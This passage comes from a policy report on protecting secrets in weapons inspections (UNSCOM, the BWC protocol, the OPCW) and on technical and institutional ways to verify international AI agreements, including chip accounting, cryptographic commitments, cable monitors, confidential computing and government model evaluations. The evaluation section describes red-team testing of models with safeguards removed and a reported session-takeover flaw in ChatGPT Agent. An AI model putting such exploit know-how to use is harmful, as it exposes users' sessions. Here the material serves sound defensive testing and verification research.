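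The revelations had a clearer effect on what came next. Russia, France and China already wanted to lift the sanctions and replace the search for old weapons with long-term monitoring. Iraq was refusing to readmit UNSCOM in its existing form, and the revelations left UNSCOM's defenders with no good answer to the charge that it was a cover for spies. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. In December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. The misuse of UNSCOM probably contributed to the break and certainly made it much harder to repair.

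### What UNSCOM achieved

UNSCOM succeeded at getting rid of weapons. A UN panel concluded in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated", though it saw critical gaps, especially on biological weapons. One team spent about three years destroying chemical weapons and their ingredients. Iraq secretly tried to continue some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped once monitoring was fully in place. UNMOVIC found that Iraq returned to such work only while inspectors were away. UNSCOM also gathered enough evidence of a biological programme to make Iraq admit to one.

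UNSCOM found as much as it did partly because governments shared secrets with it. Buchanan recalled that they gave it satellite photographs and access to defectors, which they would never have dreamed of doing two years earlier, and suppliers disclosed what they had sold to Iraq. If UNSCOM had refused all dealings with intelligence services, it would have been less compromised but would also have found less.

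The remaining gaps were mostly Iraq's fault. It had destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, against the orders it had been given, and had melted some of them down. Iraq would show inspectors a heap of mangled metal and ask them to believe that it had been 25 warheads. They weighed the pieces and looked for serial numbers, but often could not confirm the claim. Destroying the weapons this way made it almost impossible for Iraq to prove its account, even once it was telling the truth.

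Because of the break, nobody could narrow those gaps for four years, and a war followed over weapons that no longer existed. Blaming the war on the hidden antennas would go too far, because UNMOVIC inspectors were back in Iraq, and had found no such stocks, when the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. But they had been there for less than four months. If inspectors had worked through the intervening years, the claim that Iraq was rearming would have been much easier to test.

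Buchanan thought the attention to the spying was excessive and unfair to the thousands who had done dangerous work honestly. He also doubted that governments would share secrets with such a body again.

### A successor with its own payroll

UNMOVIC hired its inspectors as UN employees and trained them itself, drawing on a list of specialists from more than 50 countries. The Arms Control Association describes this as partly an attempt to stop governments from planting agents in the teams. A UN contract lets the head of the organisation choose inspectors and decline to renew those who fall short, though it cannot prevent a government from secretly recruiting one. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment. By 2003 it could buy commercial satellite pictures that showed objects 60 centimetres across, so it no longer had to rely on a government's account of what was on the ground.

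UNMOVIC's rule on intelligence was stricter than any UNSCOM had. Only the chairman and one office received the secrets that governments offered. Staff could ask a supplier to clarify a tip and could say what kinds of information would be useful, but they could not share information in return.

This protects the inspected country but may deprive inspectors of intelligence. An intelligence service wants to know whether its tip was right, if only to judge its own source, and may stop sending tips if it never hears back. UNMOVIC admits that the rule may have discouraged some governments, and says it is impossible to know how much they held back. The new staffing rules also made preparation slower. UNSCOM had been able to start almost at once, whereas UNMOVIC spent its first two years preparing, though Iraq would not let it in during that time anyway.

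The new rules had only a short test, in which UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. Saddam still accused its inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003. Nothing comparable to the hidden antennas has been revealed since, which is mildly encouraging, though the antennas stayed secret for three years.

### What a drug company would have had to show

The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale until defectors exposed the programme. In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. By March 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text with four main elements:

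- Each year, governments would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their larger vaccine plants and certain other sites that worked with dangerous microbes or could grow them in quantity.
- Small teams would visit some declared sites, picked at random, for two days at two weeks' notice. They would have no right to take samples, and the host would largely control what they saw.
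- Members could ask each other to explain a doubtful declaration, and such a question might end in a visit.
- A member that suspected a violation could ask for a full investigation.

PhRMA, the main American drug industry association, was willing to accept investigations when there was serious evidence of weapons work, but it objected to routine visits. Many modern medicines come from living cells, and a company may spend years developing a strain that produces a drug efficiently. A visitor who took a few of those cells on a swab could, in principle, enable a competitor to grow as many as it liked. A production strain is much more like an AI model's weights than a chemical recipe in this respect. Companies also feared that neighbours and investors would see a visit from weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt.

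They also doubted that the visits would achieve much. A government can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample in ordinary equipment, then sterilise the equipment before a visit. Under Tóth's text, no country would receive more than seven random visits a year. If a country declared 200 sites, each would be visited about once every 29 years on average, which would be a light burden for an honest company but would not deter a dishonest one.

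### The protections on offer

Negotiators copied most of their confidentiality rules from the chemical weapons treaty and tightened several of them. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the draft as it stood in February 2000. Under this draft, the organisation could not handle confidential material until its members had approved its security system. A state could classify anything it supplied and anything that referred to it, and the organisation had to respect the label. Staff had to record every access to a secret file and keep the record for ten years.

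A country would have 30 days to refuse clearance for any employee who would read its secrets. The chemical treaty does not give countries this veto over office staff. Employees would also sign secrecy agreements that, unlike the OPCW's, never expired. If 60 days of talks about a leak failed, a government could go to a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's.

By then the diplomats had nearly agreed on how to protect secrets. Only ten passages in these articles were still in square brackets, which marked disputed wording. One of them mattered a great deal to companies because it concerned whether anyone could waive the organisation's own immunity, so that a firm might be able to sue it.

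This would not have satisfied PhRMA. Labels and access logs protect a document once it is in the files, but the companies were worried about what a visitor might pick up in the plant. Only the way visits were conducted could address that. Several governments, including those of Britain and Brazil, held practice visits and reported that the hosts could protect their secrets. As in the trial inspections before the chemical treaty, the hosts wanted the exercise to succeed.

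### Were trade secrets decisive?

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting would not fix it. He said that the protocol would not catch cheats, that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk", and that it might weaken export controls. Few other governments wanted a protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry, and the talks stopped. At a conference that December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year.

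*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) summarises the episode as an American rejection over proprietary information. Good evidence supports a version of this account. PhRMA had lobbied against routine visits for years, officials in the Clinton administration had shared its doubts, and Mahley named business secrets among his reasons.

But a government mainly concerned with trade secrets could have demanded fewer visits, or exemptions for production strains, and Tóth's text had already moved a long way in that direction. Instead, the Bush administration rejected the whole approach, and its counter-proposals that autumn left out routine visits. European drug companies had similar secrets, yet most of their governments were ready to accept the text. The American chemical industry also had valuable processes to protect, and it had accepted inspections under the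 chemical treaty.

Military secrets look at least as important. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy. The government said the research was defensive and legal. It had not mentioned the projects in the voluntary reports that treaty members exchange, and the protocol would have made declarations of biodefence work compulsory. No published document shows that these projects decided the matter, but they gave officials a strong reason, unrelated to drug companies, to dislike declarations.

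Concern about trade secrets most likely did the damage earlier, when negotiators made the visits short, rare and easy for the host to control in order to satisfy industry and the governments that spoke for it. American officials could then say, with some justification, that such visits would catch nobody. An AI treaty could be weakened in the same way if its drafters gave in to each objection about secrecy without checking each time what the inspectors could still find out.

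### The talks in 2026

The treaty's members did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022. They set up a working group, which decides by consensus and is due to report to a conference in 2027. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly supported the draft report in August, while Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. By the end of that month, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had scheduled one more session, for 7 to 11 December 2026.

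There has been less progress than the percentage suggests. Agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails, and the paragraphs on verification only set out what further discussions might cover. The United States still raised questions about the words "legally binding" in those paragraphs. The closest thing to a new institution is a pair of bodies to review science and to help members with peaceful biology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

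Trade secrets hardly appear in the accounts of the August session, perhaps only because nobody is yet proposing factory visits. The topics that the chair set aside as too hard for open debate were economic sanctions, the role of consensus and the powers of the members' annual meeting. Iran did raise one worry about exposure in its proposal to prohibit attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, which was the only working paper submitted by the start of the session. Iran's declared nuclear sites have been bombed, so it has an obvious reason to think about who will read its next declaration.

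### When a member attacks the organisation

In April 2018 the OPCW was examining samples from Salisbury, where a nerve agent had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. It was also about to send a team to Douma. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, and Russia was backing the Syrian government, which was accused of an attack in Douma. Russia was also a member of the OPCW and sat on its Executive Council.

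On 13 April Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's computer network from near its headquarters in The Hague. The men had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane home the same day. They had planned to go on to Switzerland, where a government laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. The Dutch made this public in October, with the men's names and photographs, and Russia called the trip routine.

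Russia already had some of the Spiez laboratory's findings. On 14 April its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told an audience in Moscow that the laboratory had found traces in the Salisbury samples of BZ, a chemical that disables people but doesn't usually kill them. He said Western armies had possessed BZ and asked why the OPCW's report had left it out. Al-Bab's *Questions of Confidentiality* says that Russia had obtained the laboratory's report secretly and that Lavrov flouted the confidentiality rules by quoting it.

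The OPCW had put a chemical related to BZ in a control sample, but this explanation was confidential. When the OPCW sends samples to a laboratory, it includes some it has prepared itself, to check that the chemists find what is there and nothing else. Spiez replied that only the OPCW could comment, and the OPCW took until 18 April to explain, which meant describing part of its own quality checks. Lavrov could therefore quote selectively from a secret document for four days before anyone who knew why he was wrong corrected him.

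Russia went on using the OPCW's secrecy against it after Douma. It demanded the outside experts' reports, and when the OPCW refused in order to protect the experts' safety, Russia suggested that there had been no such experts. It also presented people it described as witnesses at a news conference, although the OPCW keeps its witnesses anonymous. Later it asked the OPCW to circulate Russian criticisms of the Douma report as an official document, which obliged the organisation to publish a detailed reply. According to Al-Bab, the OPCW had until then tried not to argue with its members in public.

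The material damage seems to have been small. The Dutch stopped the operation in The Hague before the agents could do much, as far as is publicly known, and the OPCW's findings on Salisbury stood. The consequences for Russia were also light, and they came from governments. The United States charged the four men and three other officers in October 2018, but they were out of reach in Russia. The European Union imposed sanctions on the four in 2020. Russia kept its seat on the Executive Council until 2023, when it failed to win enough votes. By then, its invasion of Ukraine had given other members a much bigger grievance.

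The OPCW's confidentiality rules were of little use here because their penalties apply to staff, and if a state has not agreed to arbitration, the Confidentiality Commission can only make recommendations to it. The members can suspend a state's rights under the treaty, as they did with Syria in 2021 over its chemical weapons, but no government publicly proposed doing this to Russia for breaking confidentiality. In practice, the OPCW's best protection was the intelligence service of its host country. The founders of an AI body might want to consider this when choosing a city, since some members will regard the host's intelligence service as a threat.

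### Why one remedy would not be enough

A friendly government used UNSCOM for spying. UNMOVIC's remedy, which was to use its own staff and equipment and to receive intelligence from governments without sharing any in return, suits that problem well. It would not have helped the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies feared any inspector who took samples, regardless of who employed the inspector, and officials with undeclared germ factories feared being asked about them on a declaration form. The protocol's inspectorate was also never created, so it had no chance to earn trust through good conduct.

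Although the OPCW had permanent staff, a settled budget and thorough rules, one of its own members attacked it. Better computer security and a quicker public reply would reduce the harm, but they would not stop a hostile member from misusing information that every member is entitled to read.

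## Can compliance be checked without revealing the secret?

A hostile member can't misuse information it never receives. Nuclear weapons scientists have worked for decades on devices that confirm one fact about a warhead and hide everything else, and researchers are now attempting something similar for AI training. Inspectors could use a few of the AI methods today, but most of the others are still designs or small prototypes. Checks on declared data centres also will not find undeclared ones.

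### A green light instead of a reading

Suppose two states agree to dismantle warheads, and inspectors must confirm that a sealed container holds one. The plutonium gives off gamma rays, which a good detector can pick up from outside. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists tried this on a cruise missile aboard a Soviet warship in the Black Sea, and identified the warhead's uranium and plutonium. But a full gamma-ray reading also contains clues to the weapon's design, so a nuclear state will not normally share it.

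An information barrier puts a simple computer between the detector and the inspectors. The detector takes the full reading, and the computer compares it with limits that both sides have agreed on. It might check whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in most weapons, and whether the mass exceeds a set minimum. It then erases the reading and turns on a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into regular use.

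Even a light that shows only yes or no reveals some information. If inspectors could change the mass limit and measure again, twenty answers could identify one value among a million. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on the questions and how many times anyone may ask them.

Both sides also have to trust the device. The host fears that it secretly stores the reading, while the inspectors fear that it shows green whatever is in the container. Once the device has been near a warhead, the host won't let the inspectors take it away to examine it. One remedy is to build ten identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which four to take home and dismantle. If the host had rigged five of the ten, the inspectors would have a 98 per cent chance of taking home at least one rigged device. They would still have to recognise the fault, which is difficult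 with modern chips.

Britain and Norway began testing these ideas together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain is not allowed to help it learn to make them, so there was a real secret to protect. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium, and British specialists played the inspectors, who followed a mock weapon through its dismantling. The project showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could design an information barrier together. It did not fully solve how to prove that nobody had altered the barrier while the host had it. The barrier also could not show that the object was a real weapon, only that it had the agreed properties.

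In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check warheads without recording the secret. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host secretly loads that detector with a count of 700 beforehand, and chooses the counts for the other detectors so that a genuine warhead brings each total to 1,000. The inspectors then see 1,000 on every detector if the warhead is genuine, and different numbers if it is a fake. They decide at random which loaded detectors to use on which warhead, so the host can't prepare a set to suit a fake. In 2016 a team tested the principle on blocks of ordinary metal. The method needs one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, for instance one from a missile that the inspectors picked.

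Unlike a warhead, which stays the same between measurements, a training run is over by the time anyone asks about it. AI inspectors would therefore have to rely on the chips, which are still there, and on records the developer can't rewrite.

### Counting and sealing the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with the simplest method. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the AI chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This shows the inspectors how many chips there are and where they are, but not what the chips compute. States willing to admit inspectors could begin as soon as they agreed on which chips to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to track chips, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors or gaming chips could also be used to break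 an agreement.

A verifier could check a newer chip's location without visiting it. The chip would answer a signal from a server at a known place, using a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 kilometres away. The verifier would learn only the chip's general area, which may matter to an army that wants to keep the exact site secret. But the method fails if anyone can extract the key, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before it could be used.

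Once inspectors know the number of chips, they can do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 438 million chip-hours available in a year. Suppose the inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 430 million of them. Even at full speed (10¹⁵ operations a second per chip), the other 8 million chip-hours would allow only about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a cap of 10²⁶. But four data centres with as many unconfirmed chip-hours could together exceed the cap, so the inspectors have to add up the unconfirmed chip-hours across the whole country.

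Some data centres could show, without accounting for every hour of computing, that they are not training large models. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires far less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The verifier would check the cables without seeing any code. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though it would suit only sites that had agreed not to train.

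Rented chips are a further problem, because the developer and the owner of the chips may be in different countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips checks that they have done so before giving them access. The Board considers this already technically feasible. The rental company would learn that a large run was coming, but it would probably know that anyway.

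### Fixing the record in advance

Inspectors need the developer's records to confirm what the chips were doing, but those records contain its most valuable secrets. A cryptographic commitment lets the developer fix the contents of those records now and show a few of them later. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code, or to find a second file with the same code. If a file is so short that someone could guess its contents, the developer adds a long random number before hashing it.

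A check on a training run could then work as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one, it saves the weights at the start and the end, the data used, and the program with its settings.
2. It hashes these files as it goes and sends the codes to the verifier, who learns how many segments there are and when each one finished.
3. The verifier checks that the code for the weights at the end of each segment is the same as the code for the weights at the start of the next.
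4. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random, and the developer brings the files for those segments into a secure setting.
5. A computer there hashes the files again to confirm that they are the ones the developer committed to. It then repeats the training from the starting weights and compares the result with the recorded end weights.
6. Only an agreed answer leaves the room, such as "segment 417 matches and took 9 × 10²² operations".

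*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for companies that pay a cloud provider to adapt a model. The customer repeats recorded blocks of the work on a protected chip and compares the results with the provider's hashes. The provider computes those hashes itself, but they are still useful as a commitment because it can't change them later. The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences, because two chips may round the same sum differently.

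### How many segments should inspectors check?

Suppose a developer commits to 1,000 segments and 2 per cent of them are false. Each random check has a 98 per cent chance of landing on a true segment. If the verifier makes 100 checks, and may draw the same segment twice, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. About 228 checks would raise it to 99 per cent. If the verifier never draws the same segment twice, 100 checks give an 88 per cent chance.

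The number of checks needed to detect misreporting depends mainly on the share of records that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if only one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the misreporting, however much traffic the data centre handled. The parties to a treaty would first have to decide how small a share of false records they want to be able to detect.

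Repeating the work takes a lot of computing time, however. If the run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, each of the 1,000 segments took 9 × 10²². A secure site with 1,000 chips working at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 2.6 days to repeat one segment and 260 days to repeat 100. If the run were divided into 100,000 shorter segments and 2 per cent were still false, checking 100 would be just as likely to find a false one and would take about 2.6 days in total. But the developer would have to store 100,000 copies of the weights. For a model with 500 billion weights, that is at least 100 petabytes, compared with one petabyte for 1,000 segments. A treaty would have to settle the number of segments before the run began.

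Honest records will sometimes fail checks too. If one true segment in a thousand failed because of a hardware fault, 228 checks of an honest developer would have a 20 per cent chance of producing at least one alarm. Naci Cankaya, in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a cosmic ray caused it. If verifiers treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if they excuse every mismatch, cheating becomes safe. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that always ends in a decision between error and malice. Nobody has yet written such a procedure for AI. Its first step could be to rerun the segment on different machines, which would disclose nothing new.

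Sampling has a more basic limit, because it tests only the records that the developer hands over. A country could pass all 228 checks and have another 50,000 chips in an undeclared building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats declared and undeclared computing as separate problems. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that the records are true and that the work complies with the rules. For undeclared work, it must confirm that known data centres did nothing else and that no hidden ones exist. Better cryptography helps with all of these tasks except ruling out hidden data centres, which requires chip sales records, intelligence and informants.

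### Watching the cables

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a way to check known data centres for undeclared work by putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. Later, the verifier could pick hashes at random and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure setting. The developer could still run an undeclared computation, but it would be hard to get the results out unnoticed.

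The proposed design has no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The developer can check that only correct hashes are leaving, but cannot interfere with them. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them. As with the warhead detectors, the protection comes partly from physics that either side can inspect.

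The design assumes someone guards the building so that no traffic bypasses the device. The device doesn't determine whether the work was permitted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. They have published a specification but haven't produced a working device.

### Where can anyone open the samples?

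The weights and data behind the chosen hashes eventually have to enter a computer that runs the verifier's checks. Chip makers already sell one kind of protected computer for commercial use, based on a technique called confidential computing. The chip keeps data encrypted while a program uses it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and issues a signed statement of exactly which program is running. A developer can supply a secret model and an evaluator a secret set of test questions. Both read the program beforehand and receive only its result.

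Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange with private data from more than one organisation. He points out that the verifier often has a secret to protect too. For example, a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass the test.

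Confidential computing shifts trust to the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. This may satisfy two Western companies, but a Chinese ministry would have to rely on an American chip to protect its secrets from Americans. Harack considers the technology good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, since nobody designed it to resist a great power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that it would withstand every state. Current versions also typically can't handle large-scale training or run the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers.

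For more sensitive material, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. The developer would train on its own hardware, which would produce commitments, and later bring the chosen records to this site. The verifier would learn whether the records obeyed the rules without revealing its tests to the developer. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and nobody has built such a centre for rival states.

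A shared centre would also be an attractive target, because every sampled segment contains a nearly complete copy of a model. Over a year, the centre might receive the best models of every member. Cankaya's system overview would keep confidential data, even when encrypted, inside the developer's monitored site. Small checking computers from each side would run there without a network connection, and the system would release answers only in an agreed format. This seems better for model weights, because a break-in would expose only one developer's models. But the verifier would have to leave its test questions at the developer's site, so a shared centre may be better for secret evaluations. Choosing who runs either kind of site is both a political and a technical decision.

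### Proofs and power meters

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared room, because it convinces the verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. The developer could keep the weights in-house and send a proof that a particular committed model produced a particular answer. Making such a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation itself. FAR.AI reports that researchers have been closing the gap over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models' answers look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Proving how a model was trained is harder, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, still classes cryptographic proofs of training as needing research and development.

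Some faster methods protect secrets less well. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that avoids proving the whole calculation and is much faster than a leading alternative. But its proofs can reveal some of the model's internal values and possibly some of its weights, and the paper leaves hiding them to future work. Until that problem is solved, a provider could use the method to show a customer that it had used the right model, but a ministry of defence could not use it to reassure a rival.

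Power meters reveal much less, because they record only how much electricity the chips draw. Training and answering questions tend to produce different patterns, so a meter might show which of the two a data centre is doing. The verifier would also learn roughly how busy the site was, which could be sensitive at a military site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a finer version of this idea on a single Nvidia H200 chip, using recordings of training, answering questions and work unrelated to AI. Scher and Thiergart had thought that classifying work this way would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead the verifier, but easier if the verifier had had temporary access to the code. Meter readings are therefore more useful for confirming other evidence than as proof on their own.

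### What engineers had built by late 2026

Two companies are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot on one rack of H200 chips that combines devices on the cables with repeated calculations. It also lists claims that such a system might confirm, such as that certain chips are only answering questions or that the model in use has passed certain tests. Amodo adds that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

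Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test of a verification system on 16 H100 chips in a government-funded research institute. The system is meant to confirm where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. The institute runs a team that tries to defeat the system, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Everyone agreed beforehand to publish the results, including failures. Such a test will be much more informative than the company's own demonstration.

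But an error of 10 per cent would be too large to settle a close case. If the true figure for a run were 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the meter could put it anywhere between about 8.6 and 10.5 × 10²⁵, on either side of the cap. Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which reports good progress on the algorithms for repeating calculations but rates the security of the computers that would run them as not on track. Attempts to break that method had not begun. Lucid hopes to change this within 18 months.

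One of the main obstacles to repeated calculation may be easing. AI models often give slightly different outputs from the same input, partly because chips can add numbers in a different order, so an honest record can look false. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes this problem for models answering questions.

### How far do the main studies agree?

All the main studies say that a full system needs more research, but they differ on what states could rely on in the meantime.

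Harack and colleagues, who made the five-year forecast for data-centre rules, are the most hopeful about hardware. One scheme they describe would combine special-purpose devices in data centres with the jointly inspected centre. They consider agreements to pool resources, such as a joint research project, already verifiable because the partners can see what their shared institution does. They rate an agreement on a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable, even after five years of serious work.

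Baker and colleagues put more weight on combining several methods. They describe six layers: security features in chips, devices on the cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance alone if states developed it fully. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation and all six were independent, they would all miss it less than one time in a thousand. But the layers are probably not fully independent. Cable devices and sensors may both depend on the same kind of secure computers for analysis, while whistleblowing and interviews both depend on whether employees stay loyal to a project that breaks the rules. With only three independent layers, the chance of a miss would be about 3 per cent.

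Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to be ready first, since they need no new technology, and expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until research advances. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they examined were years from use in 2024, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. An agreement needed next year would therefore have to let inspectors see more, and rely on the staff rules and locked rooms that chemical and nuclear inspectors already use to protect secrets. If governments waited for the technology, they could reveal less, but AI developers would keep training unchecked in the meantime.

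*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, is the newest of these studies and matters largely because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it presents as complementary approaches that vary in maturity. It also discusses how the United States and China could do research on verification that both would trust. This addresses a weakness in most of the work so far. If American engineers design a device alone, Chinese engineers will have the same doubts about it that a host has about an inspector's warhead detector, however good the design is. Britain and Norway dealt with this problem by building their detector together.

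### Judgements that still need people

A protected chip can prove that a certain model scored 31 per cent on a certain test, but not that the test covers the dangers that matter or that 31 per cent is low enough. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that even a perfectly verified rule may fail to achieve what governments wanted from it. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluating models is still young, so many important properties may be impossible to verify even if the security problems are solved.

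People also have to decide whether a mismatch was an accident, whether a refusal to open a record was reasonable, and whether a satellite picture of a new power line justifies a visit. Software can narrow these questions, for example by repeating a failed check many times, but the answers depend on the state's past conduct and what else the inspectors know. Staff interviews also need people. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid but warn that it would be open to abuse.

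Suppose the model that scored 31 per cent had been answering questions about making a virus more dangerous. One biologist might find the score reassuring, while another might worry that the right answers included the few hard steps that stop most amateurs. They would have to read the answers to settle the disagreement, which they couldn't do if a device released only the score. Some experts will therefore have to see dangerous material directly, under a confidentiality system, however good such devices become.

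## On what terms do government evaluators see AI companies' secrets now?

A few government experts already read the kind of dangerous material that only people can assess. Britain, the United States, the European Union and China have officials who test AI models or review companies' tests, but only the EU and China have general laws that require companies to cooperate.

| | Britain | United States | European Union | China |
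|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | No | No, on the published terms | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, for services open to the public |
| What officials receive | Unreleased models, often with safeguards off | The same | Written reports, and access to the model if those are not enough | The company's test results, a way to try the service, facts about training data |
| Where testing happens | The evaluator's own systems | These can include classified facilities | The law names no place | At the company, then at the regulator |
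| Who sees the results | The company and the government, sometimes an ally | The company and experts across government | EU and national officials, and experts they appoint | The company and the regulator |
| What the public gets | Pooled results and some reports on single models | Very little since mid-2026 | Summaries that companies write | A list of approved services |

### What a voluntary test involves

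The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry and has no power to demand a model. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that answer without refusing, and the written reasoning of a program that monitors for misuse. Anthropic reported similar access the same month, and neither company mentioned handing over model weights.

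Evaluators need this much access because when a model declines to explain how to grow a virus, an evaluator with only the public version can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Evaluators can measure that knowledge by testing the model with its safeguards off. They can then turn the safeguards back on and use details of their design to look for the weakest one.

The companies get free expert help in return. OpenAI said the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another trick, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

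### The American terms

The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST, the centre's parent body, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from other agencies may take part.

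That announcement does not give the confidentiality terms. The nearest thing to a public statement of them is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). The order requires officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government would have to accept suitable limits on use and disclosure, and protect the model against hackers and disloyal staff. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section on the framework authorises compulsory licensing.

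Officials finished the framework by August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. The big companies had read it by then, but developers of open models had largely been left out, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but a reason for hiding the rules on who may see a company's secrets is much harder to find. Trade panels and the chemical inspectorate publish their rules, so owners of secrets can judge the protection before they hand anything over.

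### What Brussels can demand

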